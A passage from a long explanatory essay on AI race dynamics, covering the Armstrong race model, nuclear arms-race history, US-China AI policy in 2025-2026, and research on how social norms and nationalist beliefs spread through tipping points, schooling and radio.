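Armstrong and colleagues also consider what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. With a mu of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
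| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table. When nobody knows anyone's skill, a team with four rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about the consequences of winning carelessly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

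Adding teams can instead lower the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With a mu of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only unskilled teams cut corners in this case and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled.

In the 2013 model, information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will rush. An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), gives some support for the first effect, since players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The 2013 model leaves out such responses because its teams choose only once.

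Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how skilled it is. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies that face a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they cannot monitor each other well, each keeps racing in the hope that the others will stop first. Better information about whether rivals have stopped would help, so a treaty might work best if inspectors could confirm that both sides had paused without revealing how close the race was.

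### What enmity measures

Nationalism can raise enmity in the model by making people want the glory of winning, or by making a rival seem crueller than it is. Enmity can also be high because a government has good evidence that its rival would use the technology for conquest, and the model uses the same number for both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a similar variable, the winner's advantage, which combines hostility with how quickly winning would bring military superiority.

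Reducing prejudice can still help when much of the fear is justified. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.9, of which 0.6 comes from justified fear and 0.3 from prejudice. With a mu of 1 and no information about skill, removing the prejudice cuts the risk from 44 to 17 percent. If the entire 0.9 came from justified fear, the risk would stay at 44 percent even if the two peoples came to like each other.

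Nationalism may also affect other parts of the model. Countries that insist on having their own project increase the number of teams. National pride might lead a government to underestimate the danger of its own work, whereas the teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking. Mu, however, depends mostly on the technology. Companies in the same country may race each other for money or prestige without any national feeling.

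Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their model also works when enmity differs between teams. When two teams each have an enmity of 1, the risk is 50 percent. If one team's enmity falls to 0.5, that team chooses a safety level of about 0.78. The other team chooses about 0.68, which is also safer than before, because a more careful rival is easier to beat. The risk falls to 28 percent. But the friendlier team now wins only 40 percent of the time, and a government that feared its rival might not accept that.

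### The realist reply

Realists in international relations argue that countries mistrust each other because no higher authority can enforce their promises. Even a friendly government may later give way to a hostile one. Weapons that one country builds for protection can frighten its neighbours into building more, a problem that the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. On this view, enmity between rival countries would stay high even if their people became cosmopolitan.

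*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. It also argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes a rival country more likely to race. The paper therefore rejects the view that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If these arguments are right, even a selfish country could prefer restraint.

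Hostility can also make an agreement more attractive. Suppose a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the figure used in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and a country values the outcomes as in the 2013 model. With an even chance of winning, the race is worth about 0.77 to a country with an enmity of 0.2, but only 0.51 to one with an enmity of 0.8, so the more hostile country has more reason to accept a joint halt, provided it can check that its rival has stopped. But if that country has a 90 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 0.78 to it, and it may see little point in an agreement.

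### Nuclear races

The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1939, Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard prepared a letter, signed by Einstein, warning President Roosevelt of the danger. Both were Jewish refugees from the Nazis, and their fear owed little to American nationalism. It was also reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier.

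A race that begins for a good reason can continue after that reason has gone. By 1942 the German army had concluded that it could not build an atomic bomb in time for the war, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found evidence that the Germans were far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the American project, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no prospect of building one soon.

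Even these scientists considered extinction worse than a German victory. In 1942, some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The work continued after calculations showed that ignition was practically impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in an AI race might be less careful and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

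Realists blame mistrust between states on the lack of a common authority. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed creating one to control all dangerous nuclear work. It would be able to inspect sites in every country, and no country could veto punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his scientists tested one in 1949.

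This supports the realists, since each side feared what the other might do before the new authority was strong enough to stop it. National independence also mattered, because the Soviet government did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. Historians disagree about whether either government seriously wanted the plan to succeed, so we cannot tell from its failure how much friendlier attitudes would have achieved.

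In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence agencies conclude that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for such missiles. The real number was about four, fewer than the United States had.

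Here, better information should have reduced the danger, contrary to the usual result in the 2013 model. The teams in that model may lack information, but they do not systematically exaggerate a rival's strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged Americans to exaggerate his country's strength by boasting that its factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning the truth, so correcting a false belief does not necessarily stop a programme that the belief helped to start.

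Countries can sometimes limit a race without a common authority. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, though still rivals, agreed to restrict missile defences and the number of missile launchers, and each used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. But it is easier to count missile silos by satellite than to see what an AI company is training.

### The AI race in American policy

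The American government opens its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Under the plan, it aims to remove regulatory barriers and build data centres faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this language to about 2017, when China announced its aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used the threat from China to argue against regulation and for government contracts. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission for the plan, including to argue for fewer copyright restrictions on training.

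Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race to decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction" that could become true because people believe it. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development while American companies pursue superintelligence. Some of the evidence, reported in Transformer, is that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious national attempt to build AGI would probably require.

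The fiction could come true if American efforts to stay ahead persuade Chinese leaders that they must race. When the Action Plan appeared, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

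But some of the rivalry comes from China. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators also describe a race, and claim that Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. Evidence that China has not been racing towards AGI is a good reason to doubt claims of an emergency, but a government can change its goals faster than a rival can respond.

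The opposing case is that losing to an authoritarian rival would itself be a grave risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner, who has also studied economic growth and existential risk, wrote in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. He later started a hedge fund that invests in chips and energy, which gives him a financial interest but does not make his argument wrong.

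The level of enmity that is justified depends largely on whether a dictatorship supported by AI could last for ever. If it could, its victory might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, and an enmity close to 1 might be justified. If people could eventually overthrow it, it would be more like the temporary Nazi empire that Bostrom excluded from his definition of existential risk, and an enmity close to 1 would be much too high.

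Even a justified fear of losing does not show that a country should go as fast as it can. When teams in the 2013 model know each other's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead lets it be more careful. This supports slowing a rival, for instance by restricting chip sales, as Amodei recommends, but only if the leader uses its lead for safety.

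### The United States and China in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Trump said the United States led by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A confident leader in the calculation above would behave this way, and Trump's statement suggests that he does not intend to use the lead to slow down.

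The Next Web reported that earlier that month, three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation works well, American companies speed up their Chinese rivals when they go faster, which weakens the case for racing. But it also shortens any lead the American companies could use to work on safety.

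In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would not restrict access through websites or apps, and that China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Controls like these might keep dangerous technology from spreading, but an American official could see them as retaliation.

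The United States tightened its own restrictions on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Afterwards, Trump announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying "whoever wins SI wins". SI, or super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.

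Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. He added that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

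These agreements might prevent an accidental war, but they do not limit how fast either country develops AI or how much risk it takes. They may affect the race mainly by getting officials used to exchanging information, and even that habit may be fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect China to respond to further restrictions with restrictions of its own, and one who thinks Trump's losses in the midterm elections have left him less able to keep his promises.

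### Does talk of a race change minds?

The most direct evidence on public opinion comes from an experiment in GovAI's 2019 report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which tested how Americans responded to different messages about an AI arms race with China. People who read about the dangers of such a race supported cooperation with China more strongly than military investment in AI. The other groups, including one that read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, supported both about equally. Many people evidently saw no conflict between the two policies. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its results may not hold now.

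Recent polls suggest that talk of a race has not turned most Americans against regulation. In an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might let China take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people also consider American leadership important. Neither result shows what people would have thought if they had never heard of a race.

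Politicians and officials may respond more strongly. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should take priority over regulation, as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is a well-known way to get it through Washington. But the effect of such talk is hard to separate from that of lobbying. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

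A government can describe AI development as a race and still support some safety measures. In September 2026, Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies are to monitor their models and let outside auditors check their safeguards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A government that wants to win can accept measures like these fairly easily because they need not slow its companies down much, but a binding limit on the speed of development would be harder to accept.

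## How social norms spread, hold and collapse

A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, upheld by approval and disapproval, so people who follow one are partly responding to each other. A senator who vows to beat China, for example, may mean it or may be saying what voters seem to expect. Private convictions usually change slowly, but public behaviour can change much faster, because a single election or opinion poll can change what people expect of each other almost overnight.

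### Ten people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number of others who would have to join a riot before that person did. The threshold depends on what the person wants and how much he fears arrest, which is less likely for any one rioter in a large crowd.

Suppose ten people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and soon all ten are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. If the only change were that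 the person with a threshold of 5 had a threshold of 6, the riot would stop at five people.

In general, if $r_t$ is the share of people who have joined by time $t$, and $F(r)$ is the share whose thresholds are no higher than $r$, then

$$r_{t+1}=F(r_t),$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r)=r$. Small differences can matter in large crowds too. Take 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people riot, but if it is 13, nearly everyone does. A survey of average opinion would find no difference between the two crowds.

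Granovetter warns that one cannot safely infer what people want from what a crowd does. A huge nationalist rally may contain few committed nationalists, while many may live in a city without rallies. But his example probably exaggerates how much depends on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in behaviour makes cascades less fragile. For instance, someone who usually waits for two others might occasionally join after seeing one, which would restart the stalled riot.

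### How large a minority has to be

A committed outsider could also restart the riot by joining the first rioter, which would bring in the people who are waiting for two others to riot. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many committed people it takes to overturn an established convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met a random partner and both named the same photograph of a face, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they did not. Once each group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one.

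In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with a larger share of confederates, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members used it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Centola and colleagues do not expect the threshold to be 25 percent everywhere. Their participants had no reason to care what a face was called, whereas a nationalist may regard the alternative to his view as treason. When the researchers gave the people in their computer model a bias towards the old convention, the minority needed to be only slightly larger to overturn it. But that bias was mild, so the result is weak evidence about beliefs that people would fight for.

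### Stuck with a norm that nobody wants

A norm can survive even if everyone would be better off without it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. Students repeatedly chose blue or green and then met a random partner. At first they all earned more by choosing blue, but green gradually became the higher-earning choice for more of them, and eventually for all. Everyone knew in advance that this would happen. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was heavier for the one with the less popular colour.

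A student who prefers green, and does not expect to influence anybody else, should switch once the share of others choosing green reaches

$$f=\frac12\left(1-\frac bp\right),$$

where $b$ is the gain from choosing green and $p$ is the largest possible penalty. If the gain is 40 percent of the penalty, this tipping point is 30 percent. If the gain is only 14 percent of the penalty, it is 43 percent. Some students will switch earlier in the hope of bringing the change forward. The model predicted that there would be enough of them if the tipping point was below about 35 percent, and too few if it was higher.

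| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
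| Opinion poll within the group | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The students who set their own penalties made change hardest for themselves. The later summary *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* reports that those who still preferred blue began by choosing high penalties. Students who preferred green then raised theirs too, to avoid the losses that came with attempts at change. Most of the students who led the change to green would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. Faster news discouraged them by showing them sooner that few people were following.

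Polls and information about preferences worked much better, although they changed neither the gain nor the penalty. They succeeded in nine of the twelve groups, or ten according to the later summary. Each student could see that the others wanted to change, and expected them to do so.

### Misjudged norms

Outside the laboratory, people may not know what others want. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe most others hold the opposite one. In 1968, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation.

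*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found a similar mistake among 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and the average man knew half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed.

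The researchers told half of the men the true number. They let every man choose between a gift card and registering his wife with a job-matching service. Among the men who had heard the number, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. Three to five months later, about 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. About 6 percent had gone to an interview, compared with 1 percent. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found work.

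Correcting beliefs also changed women's own job choices. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between telephone interviewing from home and better-paid interviewing in shopping malls. When the company told them that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, the share choosing the mall job rose from 18 to 33 percent.

The men seem to have reported their own views honestly, since a survey method that hides individual answers produced almost the same level of support. But a man can agree that women should be allowed to work and still dislike the idea of his own wife working. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely confirmed the misjudgement among students in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns in their answers about how women's work affects the family.

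This method can weaken an ideology only if the ideology is less popular than people think. If it is more popular, accurate information may strengthen it. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin showed this in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), using 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They told some participants that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 election, and others that Hillary Clinton had won the county. Both statements were true. They then offered everyone cash for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Half expected their decision to remain anonymous, and half expected local people to see it.

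| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

News of Trump's local victory removed the stigma without making people more willing to donate in private. Participants who heard it also thought anti-immigrant views were more common in Pittsburgh. The researchers had found a similar pattern around the election itself. Before Trump won, people were less willing to donate if they thought a surveyor would know, and his victory eliminated the difference.

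Observers became more forgiving too. In another experiment, about 1,800 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to a public donor if they believed Trump had won the donor's area. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the Democrats were less sure such a donor was xenophobic, since he might have donated only to fit in.

### What it means to make an ideology less prominent

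An idea's prominence is how often people meet it and how widely they believe others accept it. Aird suggested making harmful ideologies less prominent but did not specify what would change, which the Pittsburgh figures help to clarify. Participants who heard about Clinton's victory instead of Trump's were 13 percentage points less likely to donate in public, but almost equally willing to donate in private. This was a fall in prominence, because persuasion would also have made them less willing to donate in private.

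Nationalism could therefore become less prominent without any nationalist changing his mind, if people heard nationalist claims less often or believed that fewer of their neighbours agreed with them. Teaching, broadcasting or bans might achieve this, though bans can also provoke a backlash.

If nationalism became less visible, the risk of war could fall even if private views stayed the same. Politicians who try to outdo one another in patriotism are responding to the slogans and crowds they can see, and with fewer of both, a leader might find it easier to back down in a crisis. The change would have less effect on how people vote in a secret ballot. It could also be short-lived, because a surprising election result could bring people's private views back into the open.

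### How norms spread between countries

Governments watch one another in much the same way. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how an international norm develops in three stages. In the first, campaigners try to persuade governments to accept a new standard. If enough do, a "norm cascade" begins, and others follow because they want to look respectable or fit in with their peers. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

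Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but by 1930 only about twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, and after 1930 governments often acted without pressure from campaigners at home.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of countries have accepted a norm. This resembles the laboratory results, but countries are much less equal in influence than the students in those experiments. Support from France and Britain, which both produced landmines, probably helped the campaign to ban them in 1997. More than 120 countries signed the treaty that December, although the United States refused.

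The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shows why counting countries is not enough. About half of the world's countries have signed or joined it, but no country with nuclear weapons has.

### The nuclear taboo

The norm against using nuclear weapons has been more successful than the norm against having them. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although many officials expected them to become ordinary weapons, as earlier inventions had. In 1956, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would come to accept their use.

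No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) attributes this partly to a taboo, by which she means a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She gives much of the credit to protesters, the United Nations and countries without the bomb. The American government resisted them because it wanted to remain free to rely on nuclear weapons for its security. The military stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, by which time a tentative taboo had begun to form.

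In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Tannenwald calls fear of retaliation, the obvious alternative explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, wrong or incomplete, though she accepts that luck also played a part. Her later book of the same name examines American decisions about Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. None of the enemies in the last three wars had a usable nuclear arsenal, although North Korea and North Vietnam were allied with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

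According to a more sceptical analysis in War on the Rocks, the taboo exists but national interest has mattered much more. Its example is the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other. But fear and the taboo both favoured restraint in that crisis, so it cannot show which mattered more.

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement even more credit. In his three-volume history of the campaign against the bomb, he argues that public protest helped to prevent nuclear war and pushed governments into arms control. He cites McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser during the Vietnam War. Bundy said the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons there because of the revulsion it would have caused abroad and especially at home, rather than out of fear of Soviet or Chinese retaliation.

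Bundy knew the decisions firsthand, but public opinion was not the only reason for restraint. In 1967, scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would be of little military use in Vietnam. Protest also failed to stop the arms race for decades. In 1982, about a million people marched against nuclear weapons in New York, but the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. Wittner's case is stronger for nuclear testing, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop atmospheric tests after years of public alarm about fallout.

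Many of these protesters were not pacifists, who reject all war. A norm against one kind of weapon is much less demanding than pacifism, and violations are easier to spot. Pacifism has also been less successful. In the 1930s, more than 100,000 Britons joined the Peace Pledge Union and renounced war, but most of the country supported fighting Germany in 1939. Pacifists can also influence a democracy more easily than a dictatorship, so if they succeed in only one of two rival countries, that country could be exposed to attack.

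### Would the public object?

If leaders avoid using nuclear weapons because they fear public revulsion, the strength of that revulsion matters. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested it by asking Americans to imagine a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred to use nuclear weapons when these were as likely as conventional weapons to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when they were twice as likely. People who consider an act taboo would probably not change their minds so readily when it became more useful.

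Later experiments found a similar willingness to use nuclear weapons. In 2017, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to consider a war in which 20,000 Americans would die invading Iran. About 56 percent preferred a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians to an invasion, and nearly half still preferred it if it would kill 2 million. With Janina Dill, they found that people in Britain, France and Israel also cared a great deal about military advantage.

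But the answers depend on what people are thinking about. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found less support for the attack when they prompted people to consider the laws of war. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that support fell when people read in detail about the effects of a nuclear explosion. After a real attack, the public would see those effects on television.

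The taboo may still influence leaders despite these surveys, since they may feel it more strongly than the public or worry about allies. In November 2022, after Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine, the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible. Leaders may also overestimate how much their own citizens would object to nuclear use. If so, the taboo is a misjudged norm that helps to keep people alive, and correcting the mistake could be dangerous.

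### When leaders want a norm to survive

Leaders do not always get the norms they want, and the American government failed to prevent the nuclear taboo. But leaders have powers that nobody had in the laboratory. By the end of the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, all the students preferred green and nobody profited from keeping blue. The researchers left conflicts of interest for later work. Nationalism often involves such a conflict, because a government that represents a narrow elite may depend on nationalism for popular support.

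Suppose a government adds a punishment, $k$, for choosing green, however many others choose it. The tipping point becomes

$$f=\frac12\left(1-\frac{b-k}{p}\right).$$

If the gain from green is 40 and the largest ordinary penalty is 100, the tipping point is 30 percent without any added punishment. A punishment of 20 for choosing green raises it to 40 percent, high enough that most groups in the standard experiment would get stuck. A punishment of 60 raises it to 60 percent. In the experiment, the heavier penalty falls on those who still choose blue once most people choose green, but a government with a loyal police force can go on punishing the majority.

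A government can also forbid the opinion polls that helped the students most, or supply a committed minority of its own. Centola and colleagues mention research on anonymous commenters whom the Chinese government uses to steer social media discussion away from grievances and towards national pride.

But police officers and soldiers have thresholds too. In December 1989, Romanian soldiers fired on protesters in Timișoara. Within a week, much of the army had changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had fled the capital.

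## Changing beliefs through schools, broadcasting and mentoring

A government that can persuade people that a norm is right has less need to punish them for breaking it. Schools and broadcasters can reach almost everybody, often in childhood. To find out how well this persuasion works, researchers compare people who received a message with similar people who missed it by accident, for example because they were born a year too early for a new curriculum or lived behind a hill that blocked the signal.

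### China's new textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced a new high school politics curriculum with the stated aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. Provinces switched in different years, and only pupils starting high school after the switch used the new textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared year groups from the same province, allowing for nationwide changes.

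Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. A shift of 0.2 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The median persuasion rate was 8 percent, which means that about eight of every 100 students who would not otherwise have held the view the government wanted adopted it after using the books. The effects showed no sign of fading among students who had left school several years earlier.

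The government also wanted to strengthen a national identity that would include ethnic minorities. Students' answers moved slightly in that direction, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and they were no more likely to have cooperated with members of minorities. Perhaps their national identity was already strong, or the new books emphasized other subjects more. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. Schools can affect national feeling in other circumstances. Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that people who had spent more years in Catalan-language schooling felt more Catalan. Cantoni and colleagues point out, however, that the Catalan reform changed the language of teaching as well as its content, and that it came at a time of wide political change.

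The Chinese students were probably not just repeating answers they had learned for their exams. The new books were also meant to increase support for environmental protection, and students reciting a textbook would presumably have recited that part too, yet their support fell slightly if it changed at all. The sample is a more serious problem, because everyone in the survey attended one of China's best universities. Such students probably learned the material unusually well, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, so the books may have persuaded other pupils either less or more.

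### Children of the Third Reich

Few governments have tried harder than the Nazis to change what children believe. Membership of the Hitler Youth was compulsory, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official teaching handbook were about racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to test whether the indoctrination had lasting effects. It counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. The share of committed antisemites was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among everyone else, where it was 3.6 percent. The gap was 3.9 points when they were compared only with others born before 1950.

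Average attitudes differed less. On a seven-point scale based on more questions, the 1930s generation scored 0.35 points higher than other Germans, or about 0.3 standard deviations. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the share of extremists from 3.6 percent to about 7 percent, but the actual share was above 9 percent. This comparison is rough because the two measures use different questions, but it suggests that the teaching had an unusually large effect on some children.

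Many of those children came from places with a history of antisemitism. For every ten extra percentage points of the local vote that antisemitic parties had won between 1890 and 1912, the share of committed antisemites was 4.4 points higher in the 1930s generation, but only 0.4 points higher in other generations. Even where those parties had won no votes, the share was about four points higher in the 1930s generation than in others, so earlier prejudice was not essential.

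People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, and comparing generations cannot fully separate the effects of these experiences from the effects of what they learned at school. Those born in 1939 were only six when the war ended. Men born in the 1920s, who spent more of their youth under the Nazis, were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity, and that women born in the 1920s were more likely to be committed antisemites. This is plausible, but the result for men then depends on a guess about what the dead believed.

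The effect was no larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of it to schools and youth organisations, but they could not test this directly because both were much the same everywhere.

### Radio that inflames

Radio seems to have had more influence on what German adults did at the time. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse reception. When the Weimar government began to broadcast pro-government political news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive it. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the broadcasts, radio helped the Nazis in the last competitive election. Under the dictatorship, it led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places with a history of antisemitism, but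 had the opposite effect where antisemitism had been rare.

Broadcasts can also increase nationalism among people they were not meant for. Serbia's public radio stations aim to strengthen Serbian national identity, but their signals also reach some Croatian villages near the border. For *Cross-border media and nationalism* (2011), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues used a portable radio to test reception in 139 Croatian villages near the border, more than a decade after the war between Serbs and Croats. In villages that could receive a Serbian public station, extreme Croatian nationalist parties had won 2.6 percentage points more of the vote in 2007, when their usual share was about 7 percent. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" was also more common there.

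Many Croats in the area listened to Serbian stations, apparently because they liked the music. To calculate how many the broadcasts persuaded, DellaVigna and colleagues used a formula that is roughly

$$f=\frac{y_T-y_C}{e_T-e_C}\times\frac{1}{1-y_0}.$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of eligible voters who supported the extreme nationalists in villages with and without reception, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who listened, and $y_0$ is the share who would have supported the extreme nationalists if nobody had listened. Reception added about 1.3 votes for the extreme nationalists and 31 listeners per 100 eligible voters, and about 94 percent of eligible voters would not have supported the extreme nationalists if nobody had listened. The persuasion rate was therefore about 4 percent. That is about half the median rate for the Chinese textbooks, but students had to study those for three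 years.

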